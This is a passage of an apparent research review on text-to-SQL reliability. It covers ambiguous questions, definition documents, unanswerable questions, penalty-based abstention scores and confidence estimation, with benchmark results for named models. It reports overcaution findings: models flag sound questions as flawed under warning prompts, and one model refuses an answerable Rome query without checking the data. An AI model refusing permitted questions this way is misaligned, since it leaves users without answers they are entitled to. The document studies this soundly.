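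Chance matches have the opposite effect and shrink the measured gap between confidence and accuracy. A model with 90% confidence and a true accuracy of 70% is overconfident by 20 points. If a fifth of its wrong queries return the reference result by luck, its measured accuracy is 76% and the gap falls to 14 points. Wrong answer keys and chance matches can cancel out in the accuracy and the gap, but not in the AUROC, because both mislabel individual answers. Measuring confidence in SQL therefore requires both verified reference queries and test data on which wrong queries return wrong results. Correcting only one of these problems could make the measured gap less accurate.

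Ambiguous questions need separate treatment. If a question has two equally plausible readings, a model can write correct SQL for one and still be marked wrong because the answer key uses the other. But if the model is 95% confident that its result is what the user wanted, it is overconfident, because nothing in the question favours its reading. Removing such questions from a benchmark makes accuracy easier to measure, but also removes cases where a model should express doubt or ask what the user means.

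## Questions whose terms the database does not define

A database can hold every order a shop has taken without recording what its manager means by "sales". Suppose the shop's `orders` table now has two more orders and a date, a channel and a refund for each:

| order_id | date | channel | total | refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 October 2025 | online | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 November 2025 | store | 50 | 0 |
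| 3 | 5 December 2025 | online | 80 | 30 |
| 4 | 15 January 2026 | online | 40 | 0 |

On 10 February 2026, the manager asks: "What were sales last quarter?" A query has to make at least three choices:

- Which sales: all orders, or only online ones?
- Which calendar: October to December, or November to January, if the shop's financial year ends in January?
- Do returns count: should the query subtract refunds?

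Together they allow eight answers:

| Quarter | All orders | All orders minus refunds | Online | Online minus refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December | 230 | 200 | 180 | 150 |
| November to January | 170 | 140 | 120 | 90 |

Each of these figures comes from a simple, valid query, and nothing in the schema favours one of them. The question is underspecified, meaning that even someone who knows the schema and the data could reasonably write more than one query for it. An underspecified question is different from one with no valid answer.

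### Open and specific requests

In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested whether models mention such choices. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna sets of three requests that differ in a single choice. The open request leaves the choice to the model, and the two specific requests each state a different option.

In one set, the open request is for the "average rental price per day" of films. One specific request is for the average of each film's daily price, and the other is for the average price divided by the average rental time. If two films cost $6 each, one for two days and one for six, the first method gives ($3 + $1)/2 = $2.00 and the second gives $6/4 = $1.50. All four models used the first method for the open request. Two mentioned that there was a choice, but only Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave the second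 result.

The specific requests show why a model leaves out an interpretation. If the model fails the specific request for that interpretation, it can't write the query. If it answers both specific requests correctly but gives only one result for the open request, it can do the missing calculation but doesn't report it. The prompt told the models to state any important assumption the request left open and to write SQL for other interpretations the request supported.

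Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the requests for real databases, and 307 sets passed automatic checks. Two of the researchers then removed 75, mostly because the wording or a convention already favoured one interpretation. They dropped another 28 because the reference queries in Spider and BIRD almost always settle that type of choice the same way, which left 204.

The models answered 80 to 98% of the specific requests correctly. Even in sets where a model had answered both specific requests correctly, it often didn't give both results for the open request. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. Across all 204 sets, the models mentioned the choice in 38 to 70% of their answers to the open requests. They rarely did so when the request was specific, and each model called the choice open in at most one of its 204 answers to those requests.

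Ties were the hardest type of choice to notice. If two products share first place, a query ending in `LIMIT 1` returns only one of them, and nothing in a request for "the best-selling product" suggests a tie. No model gave both results for more than one of these sets.

Xu and colleagues also used AMBROSIA, an older benchmark of questions that people wrote to be ambiguous. The ambiguity is in the wording, as in "orders and refunds from March", where "from March" may or may not apply to the orders. Each question comes with an unambiguous version for every interpretation. Each model was tested on 120 ambiguous questions, and the models could compute 49 to 66% of the interpretations they had left out. Even when a model answered every unambiguous version of a question correctly, it gave all the interpretations of the ambiguous one only 12 to 28% of the time.

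On the researchers' own request sets, the models could compute 72 to 94% of the interpretations missing from their answers, so the main problem there was failure to report them. On AMBROSIA, a third to a half of the omissions came from an inability to write the right query.

### Confidence in the query and confidence in the interpretation

Xu and colleagues did not ask the models how confident they were, so their results do not measure overconfidence directly. But they show that confidence in an answer has two parts:

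$$P(\text{answer is what the user wanted}) = P(\text{right interpretation}) \times P(\text{right query} \mid \text{right interpretation}).$$

Suppose the usual choices about sales, calendar and returns each have an independent 80% chance of being what the manager wants. A query that makes all three matches the manager's meaning only $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of the time. If the model writes the query correctly 95% of the time, its answer has about a 49% chance of being what the manager wanted. A model whose reported confidence reflects only whether its SQL correctly implements those choices would report 95%.

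Repeating a question doesn't reliably reveal that it is ambiguous. On 55 randomly chosen sets, the researchers asked each model for SQL five times without an explanation. No model's five queries included both interpretations in more than 14 sets, because the models mostly repeated the same one. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered once with an explanation, it included both interpretations in 34 sets.

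A model that can compute an alternative may not have considered it when it answered the open request. Asking about alternatives separately does produce more of them. In Decide-then-answer, a method from Xu and colleagues, the model first lists the possible interpretations and then answers each one in its own call. On 111 open requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both results for 78 with this method, compared with 64 when a single call also invited alternatives. For GPT-6 Sol, the number rose from 47 to 62. The paper emphasises a larger gain of 63 percentage points, but that gain is over a system that returns only one query and so could never give both results.

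The models often answer without mentioning an available alternative interpretation that should lower their confidence. When they did state which interpretation they used, the statement matched the SQL in 99 to 100% of the answers, so users can read it to check whether the model answered the intended question.

### A document of definitions

A company can also reduce the number of choices by writing down what its terms mean. Software firms call these definitions a semantic layer. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested the effect on 100 questions about Contoso, a fictional retailer whose sample database has 25 tables.

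Three models answered every question twice, once with only the schema and once with an added document. They had one attempt each time and could not run queries to explore the data. The document explains which table to use for which kind of sales, how to calculate measures such as the return rate, and how the data encode special cases. The paper gives the document's length as both 4 KB and 8,969 characters, which is closer to 9 KB.

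One reference query ran out of memory, so the results cover 99 questions:

| Model | Schema only, % right | With definitions, % right | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5 | 67.7 | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5 | 68.7 | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 68.7 | 27 | 4 |

The definitions corrected several mistakes that produced no error message. With only the schema, models often added up daily stock counts, which made the inventory figure about 1,000 times too large. They also calculated "last quarter" from today's date, although the data end in 2009, and got empty results. The document specifies that they should use the latest stock count and treat 31 December 2009 as the current date.

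Both authors work for Cube, a company that sells semantic layers, and they supplied the document themselves. The analyst who wrote it knew the database but had not seen the questions in their final form. The authors deliberately included questions that depend on the database's conventions, so the size of the improvement partly reflects that choice.

Some of the improvement also comes from following a convention rather than from better SQL. In this test, "sales" without further detail means online sales, but the schema doesn't show this. A model that added up sales from all channels gave a reasonable answer but was marked wrong. The definitions would serve the same purpose in a real company, where employees need figures that follow the company's conventions.

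About a third of the answers were still wrong when the models had the document. Many of these questions involved percentiles, correlations or other calculations that the document did not define, or needed long queries with several steps. Rumiantsau and Fokeev found no significant difference between the three models in either condition, but a difference of 5 points could easily go undetected with only 99 questions. They describe the paper in its title as a benchmark of hallucination, but they report only accuracy and don't count how many wrong answers came without an error message.

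### Evidence from other researchers

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on BIRD in 2023, with and without the benchmark's hints. The hints include formulas, explanations of terms, synonyms and notes on how the database stores a value, such as `pos = C` for a basketball centre. With them, GPT-4's accuracy on the test set rose from 34.88% to 54.89%. People improved by almost the same amount, from 72.37% to 92.96%, so even skilled SQL writers often could not work out the expected query from the question and the database alone.

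These results are now mainly of historical interest. The model that Zhu and Choi trained gets more than 90% of BIRD's questions right when it is given hints and scored against corrected reference queries. The hints are also more helpful than anything a company is likely to have. BIRD's annotators recorded them while writing the reference queries, and *DIVER* (2026) found that the hints overlap with the queries so much that it describes them as leaking the answers. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) treats tests without hints as more realistic, because no company supplies a hint for each question.

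A study of drug safety used a general document instead. Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2025), in *Automating pharmacovigilance evidence generation*, took 60 questions from the logs of people who used a safety database at the drug company GSK. The database has more than 500 tables, and the largest has nearly 1.3 billion rows. GPT-4 wrote a query for each question under three conditions, and an expert compared the queries and results with reference queries:

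| Material available | Right | Right after one or two small edits | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full schema, 290 pages | 5 (8.3%) | 8 | 47 |
| Full schema and a context document | 47 (78.3%) | 8 | 5 |
| Schema of the 33 necessary tables only | 6 (10.0%) | 24 | 30 |

The context document contained business rules, a glossary and the definitions of the 33 necessary tables. It defined a "new case," for example, as one that is unassigned or that the assignee has not yet accepted. Someone asked how many follow-up letters had gone to patients. The database has no table of letters, but according to the document, they are stored as attachments with "FU Attempt" in their classification.

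The third condition suggests that the explanations mattered more than the shorter list of tables, which alone raised accuracy only from 8.3% to 10.0%. But the system split the documents into pieces of up to 1,000 characters and gave GPT-4 only the seven that seemed most relevant to the question. GPT-4 therefore received at most about 7,000 characters, a tiny part of the 290-page schema. Some of the improvement may have come from a compact document that was easier to search.

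The study is independent of Cube, although Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite it and wrongly attribute it to Bayer. The researchers built the system they tested, and they used only one database and a model that is now old. Together with the BIRD results, the study makes it credible that definitions help, but 70 points is not a reliable estimate of how much they would help elsewhere.

### Databases from real companies

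Newer tests on private databases show much lower accuracy, even when models receive definitions. For *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,066 questions from the logs of one company's employees, on topics such as finance, treasury and human resources. They replaced sensitive details and translated the questions from Chinese. Experts wrote the reference queries, short hints for individual questions, and longer documents about the business.

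The best of eight systems was Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also gave 212 of the questions to human experts:

| Material in addition to the schema | Claude Code, all questions, % | Claude Code, 212 questions, % | Experts, 212 questions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 6.1 | 33.5 |
| Long document | 15.9 | 14.6 | 46.2 |
| Short hints | 21.4 | 20.3 | 84.0 |

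The experts matched only a third of the reference queries without help but 84% with the hints, which shows how much information the questions left out. Claude Code also improved when given the relevant definitions, but it still failed on most questions.

Liao and colleagues classified 982 wrong queries from another model, Qwen 3.6 Max. The main error was a wrong filter, such as a missing condition, in 54.6% of them, and the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or part of the company, in 14.4%. Mistakes about sales or the calendar in the shop's question would be errors of these kinds. A model can make them because it lacks a definition or because it fails to apply one.

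The eight systems averaged only 0.1% on the 351 finance questions with the hints. Such a low score might mean both that the questions are hard and that the reference results require details the hints don't mention. All the data come from one company, so the overall scores may not be typical of other companies.

Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024) removed as much ambiguity as they could from the questions in *BEAVER*, a benchmark they later updated with newer models. Annotators had to word each question so that it had only one expected result. The benchmark uses private databases from a university, a research laboratory and a housing operator, with 812 tables in total. Of its 9,128 questions, 254 are based on real queries and the rest on new queries built from the same patterns.

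Even so, GPT-5.2 got only 10.8% of questions right with ReFoRCE, an agent that explores the database and compares several candidate queries. Accuracy rose to 30.1% when the researchers supplied the right tables, joins and columns, defined special terms, and broke each question into steps.

A clear question can still use terms that are hard to find in the database. One question is about rooms in the "Stata building", which the table of rooms lists only under the number 32, so the model has to find the connection in another table. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of such terms separately from that of query complexity. ReFoRCE averaged 32.0% across seven models on simple queries with specialist terms, 7.2% on complex queries without them and 5.4% on complex queries with them. Much of this benchmark's difficulty would therefore remain even if the terms were defined.

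### Is an unannounced interpretation a hallucination?

Rumiantsau and Fokeev use the term "silent hallucination" for SQL that runs but has the wrong meaning. This would include a query that counts sales from all channels because the model has not been told that the company counts only online sales. Xu and colleagues call this a silent choice instead, because the result is correct under one interpretation.

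If a hallucination is output that the given table, schema or data does not support, a query that returns 230 for the shop's sales is not a hallucination, because the orders exist and the sum is right. But the data do not support the sentence "Sales last quarter were 230", because it presents one of eight possible answers as the only one. They do support "Orders from October to December came to 230 before refunds", which reports the same query result.

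It is more useful to count reasonable but unannounced interpretations separately from hallucinations. The main argument for counting the first sentence as a hallucination is its effect on the user. For a manager who wanted online sales after refunds, the correct figure is 150, and 230 is as misleading as an invented number. But 230 is correct for a colleague who wanted all orders before refunds. The remedies also differ, since an invented column or a faulty join requires a new query, while an unannounced choice may require only a sentence that states it.

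This category should exclude interpretations that almost nobody would intend. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference query counts matching rows and returns 2,260, but those rows cover only 55 different accounts. Xu and colleagues treat this as an open choice because the question lacks a word such as "different". But someone who asks for a number of accounts is unlikely to want each account counted once per transaction. The reference query contains the same kind of mistake as the join that turned the shop's total of 150 into 250.

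Definitions can also change how an answer should be classified. When a model sees only Contoso's schema, it can reasonably interpret "sales" as sales from all channels. If the prompt also includes a document that defines "sales" as online sales, a query that totals all channels contradicts that document and meets the definition of intrinsic hallucination that Zhang, Fu and colleagues used for financial reports.

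## Questions the database cannot answer

Suppose the shop's manager asks, "How much profit did we make in December?" The `orders` table has one order from that month, with a total of 80 and a refund of 30. A model might subtract the refund and answer 50, which is revenue after refunds, not profit. The database has no record of costs, so no query can calculate the profit.

A question is unanswerable if no query over the given schema can fulfil the request. Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, define this formally. Let $f(q, D, K)$ be the set of queries that correctly answer question $q$ on database $D$, given any extra definitions $K$. The question is unanswerable if

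$$f(q, D, K) = \emptyset,$$

and ambiguous if the set contains at least two queries that can return different results. A question can be unanswerable for several reasons:

- A column or table is missing, like the shop's costs.
- A link is missing. A university database may list teachers and courses but not who teaches which course.
- An outside fact is missing, such as which films were nominated for an Oscar.
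- The question assumes something false, for example that one episode both won and lost the same award.

A question can be answerable even if its query returns no rows. If the manager asks which online orders came in November and there were none, an empty result is the right answer.

*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model substituting a similar column for a missing one. GPT-3.5 was asked for the average attendance capacity of an orchestra's shows. The database records each show's attendance but not its capacity. The model wrote `SELECT avg(attendance) FROM show`, which returned 1326.4. GPT-4o checked the question beforehand and the query afterwards, and missed the problem both times.

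### Flawed questions and their originals

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models notice such problems. The researchers made 1,800 flawed questions from Spider and BIRD and kept the original of each for comparison. For 1,600 of them, GPT-5.1 rewrote the original to introduce a single flaw. Gemini 2.5 Pro and then human reviewers rejected most of its 15,192 rewrites. For the other 200, the researchers kept the question but removed part of the schema it needs.

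The benchmark has 200 questions for each of nine types of flaw. Five types make a question impossible to answer with a query. The other four make it unclear or incomplete, so 800 of the 1,800 questions are closer to requests with several valid readings.

Sixteen models answered all 3,600 questions with three different prompts:

- The standard prompt asked for SQL. The reply format allowed a model to leave the SQL empty and give a reason.
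- The warning prompt added that the question might contain errors and told the model to check this first.
- The assertion prompt stated that the question was flawed, which was false for the originals.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies to flawed questions, and their grades agreed closely with those of two people on a sample. The table shows how often models noticed the flaw in a flawed question and how often they wrote SQL for a sound one, in percent:

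| Model | Flaw noticed: standard | Warning | Assertion | SQL for sound question: standard | Warning | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2 | 67.3 | 85.3 | 98.4 | 96.9 | 78.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7 | 71.7 | 93.2 | 100.0 | 95.5 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.2 | 70.6 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 94.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2 | 89.8 | 97.8 | 93.8 | 45.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5 | 72.3 | 96.8 | 99.2 | 73.7 | 0.4 |
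| Average of all 16 | 31.9 | 67.2 | 93.1 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 52.3 |

With the standard prompt, even the best model missed just over half of the flaws. The newer Claude and GPT models noticed more than their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.6 (28.1%) and GPT-5.4 (26.1%). But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed 24.7%, far fewer than the older DeepSeek V3.2. Models sometimes noticed a flaw and wrote a query anyway. They averaged 17.7% on a scale where 100% means always declining to write SQL for a flawed question.

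The warning more than doubled the share of flaws that models noticed, but its effect depended on the type of flaw. On average, models noticed about 85% of flaws across the five types that make a question impossible to answer with a query, compared with 45% across the four types that make it unclear or incomplete. They noticed 97.2% of contradictions within a question and 92.3% of requests for something the schema clearly lacks, such as an actor's email address. When the researchers had removed part of the schema instead, models noticed only 58.6%. The rewritten questions may make the mismatch more obvious than it would be in practice.

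The warning also led models to call 17.4% of the original, sound questions invalid, although they still wrote SQL for some of these. With the assertion prompt, they called 67.9% invalid. That prompt is impractical in a real system because it tells models that every question is flawed, but the result shows that models can reach a high detection rate by agreeing with the prompt instead of examining the question.

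*Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner et al., 2025) cites a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20% of users' questions were flawed. With the warning, models called about 70% of flawed questions invalid. Out of 100 questions from that product's users, they would correctly flag about 14 of the 20 flawed ones and wrongly flag about 14 of the other 80.

Some of the false alarms may be justified. Lin and colleagues count every original question as sound, but Jin and Zhu's audit found ambiguous questions in BIRD. PremiseSQL takes most of its BIRD questions from a filtered version of that dataset, which may reduce this problem.

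### Silent assumptions and misread evidence

Lin and colleagues then examined how models went wrong on 8,000 flawed questions and prompts. A case counted as a failure if the model wrote any SQL or did not identify the right flaw, so it could include a refusal for the wrong reason. The sample left out cases where the model had identified the flaw but answered anyway, and all questions with part of the schema removed. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the failures with four mechanisms, and a label counted only if both models chose it:

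| Mechanism | Share of failures, % | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption injection | 72.6 | Adds a value, definition or substitute column that nothing supports |
| Misuse of context or evidence | 10.8 | Draws a wrong conclusion from the schema or sample rows about what the database contains |
| Contradiction reinterpretation | 1.4 | Changes incompatible conditions so that a query can meet them |
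| Constraint omission | 0.9 | Drops a clear condition without replacing it |

A failure could have several labels, and 16.3% had none.

One flawed question is how many "serious" allergies a patient has. The database describes each allergy but does not record its severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the descriptions for the words "serious" and "severe", which works only if the people who wrote them used these words consistently. GPT-5.4 mentioned that there was no severity column but still counted all the patient's allergies. ChatGLM-5.1 explained the problem and wrote no query. A user who saw only the result of either query couldn't tell that the database can't identify serious allergies.

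Stronger prompts changed the kind of mistake models made. Assumption injection fell from 81.0% of failures with the standard prompt to 31.1% with the assertion prompt, while misuse of evidence rose from 1.5% to 58.1%. Misuse of evidence also became more common in absolute terms, even though there were far fewer failures with the assertion prompt. A sample roughly proportional to the number of failures under each prompt contained about 67 such cases with the standard prompt and 569 with the assertion prompt.

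A typical mistake of this kind is to treat a few sample rows as the whole table, and models also make it when the database can answer the question. When asked when Rome ("Roma" in the data) hosted the Olympic Games, Claude Opus 5.5 declined to write a query because the city was not in the rows it had seen, although a query would have searched the full table. A prompt that makes models more suspicious can therefore prevent some unsupported answers but also lead models to refuse questions without checking the data.

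### Scoring that penalises wrong answers

Execution accuracy gives a system no credit for declining a question. Researchers working on hospital records developed a score that does. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, describe a competition based on questions that more than 200 staff at a South Korean hospital wanted to ask. The test had 1,167 questions, of which 233 were unanswerable. Each decision earned a score:

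$$
\text{score} =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{correct SQL for an answerable question}\\
1 & \text{abstaining on an unanswerable question}\\
0 & \text{abstaining on an answerable question}\\
-c & \text{wrong SQL, or any SQL for an unanswerable question}
\end{cases}
$$

The penalty $c$ is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. If $R$ is the share of decisions that earn a point and $W$ is the share that incur the penalty, the average score is $R - cW$.

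Suppose two systems each receive 80 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones:

| | Bold system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 72 | 58 |
| Answerable: wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Answerable: abstained | 0 | 20 |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 14 | 19 |
| Unanswerable: wrote SQL | 6 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 86 | 77 |
| Score with $c = 10$ | −54 | 47 |

The bold system gets more answerable questions right and scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty. But it gives 14 wrong answers, and the cautious system gives three. With a penalty of 10, the bold system scores $86 - 140 = -54$ and the cautious system scores $77 - 30 = 47$. The cautious system scores higher whenever the penalty $c$ exceeds 9/11, or about 0.82.

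On a question known to be answerable, a system with a probability $p$ of being right should answer only if $p - c(1-p)$ is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{c+1}.$$

With $c = 10$, it has to be at least 91% likely to be right. An overconfident system overestimates $p$, so it will answer too often under this rule.

The competition ranked teams by their score with $c = 10$. The organisers also calculated a score with $c$ equal to the number of questions, so that a single mistake outweighs all the right decisions. The number of wrong answers below follows from the difference between the scores:

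| Team | Score with no penalty | Wrong answers | Score with $c = 10$ | Score with $c = 1{,}167$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.2 | 8 | 81.3 | −711.8 |
| PromptMind | 82.6 | 9 | 74.9 | −817.4 |
| AIRI NLP | 68.9 | 29 | 44.0 | −2,831.1 |
| Project PRIMUS | 14.1 | 849 | −713.4 | about −84,900 |
| Always abstain | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The winning team gave only eight wrong answers but still had a heavily negative score under the strictest rule. None of the eight teams scored above zero under that rule. The models are now old, and the winners trained theirs for this particular database, partly on labels the model had generated for the test questions. A hospital system could not be trained this way on questions it had not yet received.

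TrustSQL, by largely the same research group, contains a reversal like the one in the worked example. On questions about airline flights, one system used GPT-4o to screen the questions and GPT-3.5 to write the SQL. It scored 88.9 with no penalty and −2.5 with $c = 10$. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o also check the finished queries, the system scored 54.5 with no penalty and 51.4 with $c = 10$.

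But the more cautious system, which had the extra check, was hardly useful, because it correctly answered only 9.0% of the answerable questions about flights. Half of TrustSQL's questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains scores 50. Reports of a penalty score should therefore include the share of answerable questions that the system answers correctly. They should also justify the choice of $c$, because it can change which system scores highest.

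### Two ways to detect unanswerable questions

A model may represent internally that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports this for reasoning models on problems that don't involve databases. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses such internal signals to stop a text-to-SQL system before it writes a query.

The model processes the schema and the question as usual. A small additional network then reads the activations from one of the model's middle layers and estimates the probability that the question is answerable. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the system refuses. Most of the prompt describes parts of the schema unrelated to the problem, so the network includes gates that can suppress irrelevant signals. On the TriageSQL benchmark, the network had an F1 score of 87.1%, compared with 70.4%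 for a simple linear classifier.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on three sets of database questions and one set of questions about prose. Their "unanswerable" class includes ambiguous questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average F1 score was 88.5%, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method. With Qwen3-8B, it was 88.8%, compared with 84.6%. DeepSeek-Chat scored 83.2% when simply instructed to judge whether each question was answerable.

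F1 can make refusal look better than it is. If half of the questions are unanswerable, a system that refuses everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. On TriageSQL, LatentRefusal with Qwen3-8B had a recall of 99.8%, a precision of 77.2% and an accuracy of 85.0%. These figures imply that about half of the questions were unanswerable and that the system refused about 30% of the answerable ones. A lower threshold would reduce refusals of answerable questions, but the system would miss more unanswerable ones.

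The method adds about 2 milliseconds per question and does not run any SQL. Training takes about 300 labelled questions and ten minutes on one GPU. But the method needs access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial services, and Ren and colleagues had to train the network separately for each set of questions. The method also sometimes missed a mismatch between similar terms, such as revenue and gross profit, the kind of substitution made in the shop's profit question.

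Query Carefully, a system by Saxer and colleagues, changes only the prompt. It gives Llama 3.3 70B the schema of a cancer database, rules on when to refuse, and examples similar to the new question. The researchers tested it on 80 problematic questions, ten of each of eight types. It detected about 37% of them with the rules alone, and nearly 80% when the prompt also included five examples each of answerable and unanswerable questions.

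Detection was almost perfect for questions about missing columns, questions outside the database's subject and requests that SQL can't handle. It was 50% for questions about missing values, which a model can't infer from the schema, and 30% for questions that could refer to several columns. Each type had ten questions, so one question changes its detection rate by 10 percentage points.

This approach needs no training or access to the model's internals, but someone has to write the examples, and they make every prompt longer. The test probably overstates how well it works, because the unanswerable examples came from the same 80 questions used to test it, with only the question under test left out. The approach handled refusals well, but only 50 to 60% of the results on 99 answerable questions were correct.

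The two benchmarks also differ in what counts as unanswerable. Saxer and colleagues want the system to refuse a request for genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues", because the database has no such value. In PremiseSQL, the question about Rome counts as sound even if the query returns no rows. An empty result is a reasonable answer if the table is complete, but it can mislead if the table covers only some of the cases the user has in mind.

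### Systems that can ask the user

A good system should ask a question when the user can resolve the problem, and otherwise explain the problem. ABISS tests both by letting a system write SQL, ask a question or explain why the database can't provide an answer. Three large language models play the user, and they clarify ambiguous requests but refuse to clarify unanswerable ones, because nothing the user adds can supply a missing column.

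Sullutrone and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 122 billion parameters on questions about BIRD and Spider databases. Each model first classified the question, for example as one with a missing link between tables. It then handled the conversation twice, once with its own classification and once with the correct one. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

| Task | BIRD, own classification | BIRD, correct classification | Spider, own classification | Spider, correct classification |
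|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL for answerable questions | 45.0 | 44.9 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| SQL for ambiguous questions | 17.6 | 32.3 | 22.6 | 39.8 |
| Explanation for unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 87.6 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Models could usually explain what was missing when given the type of problem. Without that information, missing links between tables were the hardest to diagnose. In the university example, the database has a table of teachers and a table of courses, and the model has to detect that nothing connects them.

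When a user's question was ambiguous, models asked at least one clarifying question in only 40.9% of conversations if they classified the question themselves, compared with 99.5% if they were given the correct classification. Even after the user gave a useful reply, many models wrote the wrong SQL.

Errors in the benchmark probably lower these scores. Two experts checked a small sample of the BIRD questions and judged the reference SQL correct in 75.0% of them and the reference explanation in 78.1%. The benchmark labels a question "unanswerable" when three language models have tried and failed to write a valid query for it, which is evidence, but not proof, that no valid query exists. The simulated users are also more cooperative than some real users, who may give vague answers or change their minds.

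### Unanswerable questions about prose

Models also answer questions when a text does not contain the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including ones with unknown answers, false premises and missing details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. PremiseSQL also shows no consistent benefit from size. With the warning, the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 detected 78.0% of flaws and the 397-billion-parameter version 72.3%. The AA-Omniscience results show that some newer models decline far more often when they lack an answer from memory, so the 2025 findings may not apply to them.

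The closest comparison between prose and databases comes from Ren and colleagues, who ran the same methods on SQuAD 2.0. This benchmark consists of questions about short passages, including some questions that look answerable but are not. DeepSeek-Chat scored an F1 of 87.4% on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 97.2%, 77.8% and 70.3% on the three sets of database questions. LatentRefusal with Qwen3-8B scored 88.6% on the prose and 98.8%, 87.1% and 80.9% on the databases. In both cases, the prose score falls within the range of the database scores.

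These tests differ too much to show whether models recognise unanswerable questions better in prose or in databases. The questions concern different facts and have different flaws. The lowest database scores come from AMBROSIA, whose problematic questions are ambiguous, whereas SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions lack an answer in the passage. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) also points out that SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions have no matching answerable versions, unlike those in PremiseSQL. A closer comparison would put the same facts in a passage and a database, remove the same fact from both, and ask the same question before and after the removal.

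## Which confidence signals catch wrong SQL

A model can also write wrong SQL when the database holds all the data needed to answer the question, as with the join that turned the shop's total sales of 150 into 250. That query runs without an error, so the user gets no warning unless the system attaches a confidence score. The score can come from the probabilities of the query's tokens, from agreement among several queries generated for the same question, or from a model that checks the finished query.

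### Token probabilities

Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024), in *Text-to-SQL Calibration*, compared token probabilities with self-checks on 31 databases from Spider and BIRD. Their main self-check was P(True) in its original form, based on token probabilities. They rescaled all scores using graded queries from other databases. Each cell gives the AUROC on Spider, then on BIRD:

| Scoring model | Product of token probabilities | Geometric mean | Lowest token probability | P(True) |
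|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.785 / 0.746 | 0.620 / 0.697 | 0.689 / 0.667 | 0.489 / 0.588 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.797 / 0.747 | 0.580 / 0.692 | 0.655 / 0.655 | 0.804 / 0.796 |

With the small model, the product was far better than the self-check, which was no better than guessing on Spider. With the larger model, the self-check was about as good as the product on Spider and better on BIRD. The paper's subtitle, "No Need to Ask", therefore fits only the small model. The way a model is asked also matters, since GPT-4's stated probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.598 on Spider and 0.584 on BIRD.

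The product of the token probabilities did better than their geometric mean, even though it penalises long queries. Suppose a 10-token query has one doubtful token and a 50-token query has two, each with a probability of 30%, while every other token has a probability of 99%. The geometric mean is 0.88 for the short query and 0.94 for the long one, so it ranks the long query higher despite its extra doubtful token. The products are 0.27 and 0.06, which rank the short query higher.

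Even the product is hard to use as a filter. On BIRD, a system that ran only queries with a rescaled score of at least 90% would have run 2.8% of the correct queries, and about 27% of the queries it ran would have been wrong. Rescaling on graded queries from the same databases would have raised the share of correct queries it ran to 8.7%, but about 35% of the queries it ran would then have been wrong.

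*Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to identify which part of a query is doubtful. A model writes 20 queries for the same question, and a program counts how many contain each clause of the chosen query. In the shop example, all 20 might contain `SELECT SUM(total)` but only 12 might join `order_items`, giving frequencies of 1.0 and 0.6. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong `SELECT` clause had a frequency of only 0.15.

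An extended form of Platt scaling, like the one Voss used with facts about the table, then combines the frequencies and the token probability into one score, using weights fitted on about 1,000 graded queries. For Llama 3.1 70B on BIRD, ordinary rescaling of the token probability cut the ECE from 0.234 to 0.055. Adding the frequencies cut it further to 0.031 and raised the AUROC from 0.665 to 0.717. Across the four combinations of model and benchmark tested, the AUROC rose by 0.035 to 0.059.

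*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) also favours token probabilities. The best method in the study adjusted them for the structure of SQL, while methods based on agreement were simple but slow and costly.

### Correct queries discarded on unfamiliar databases

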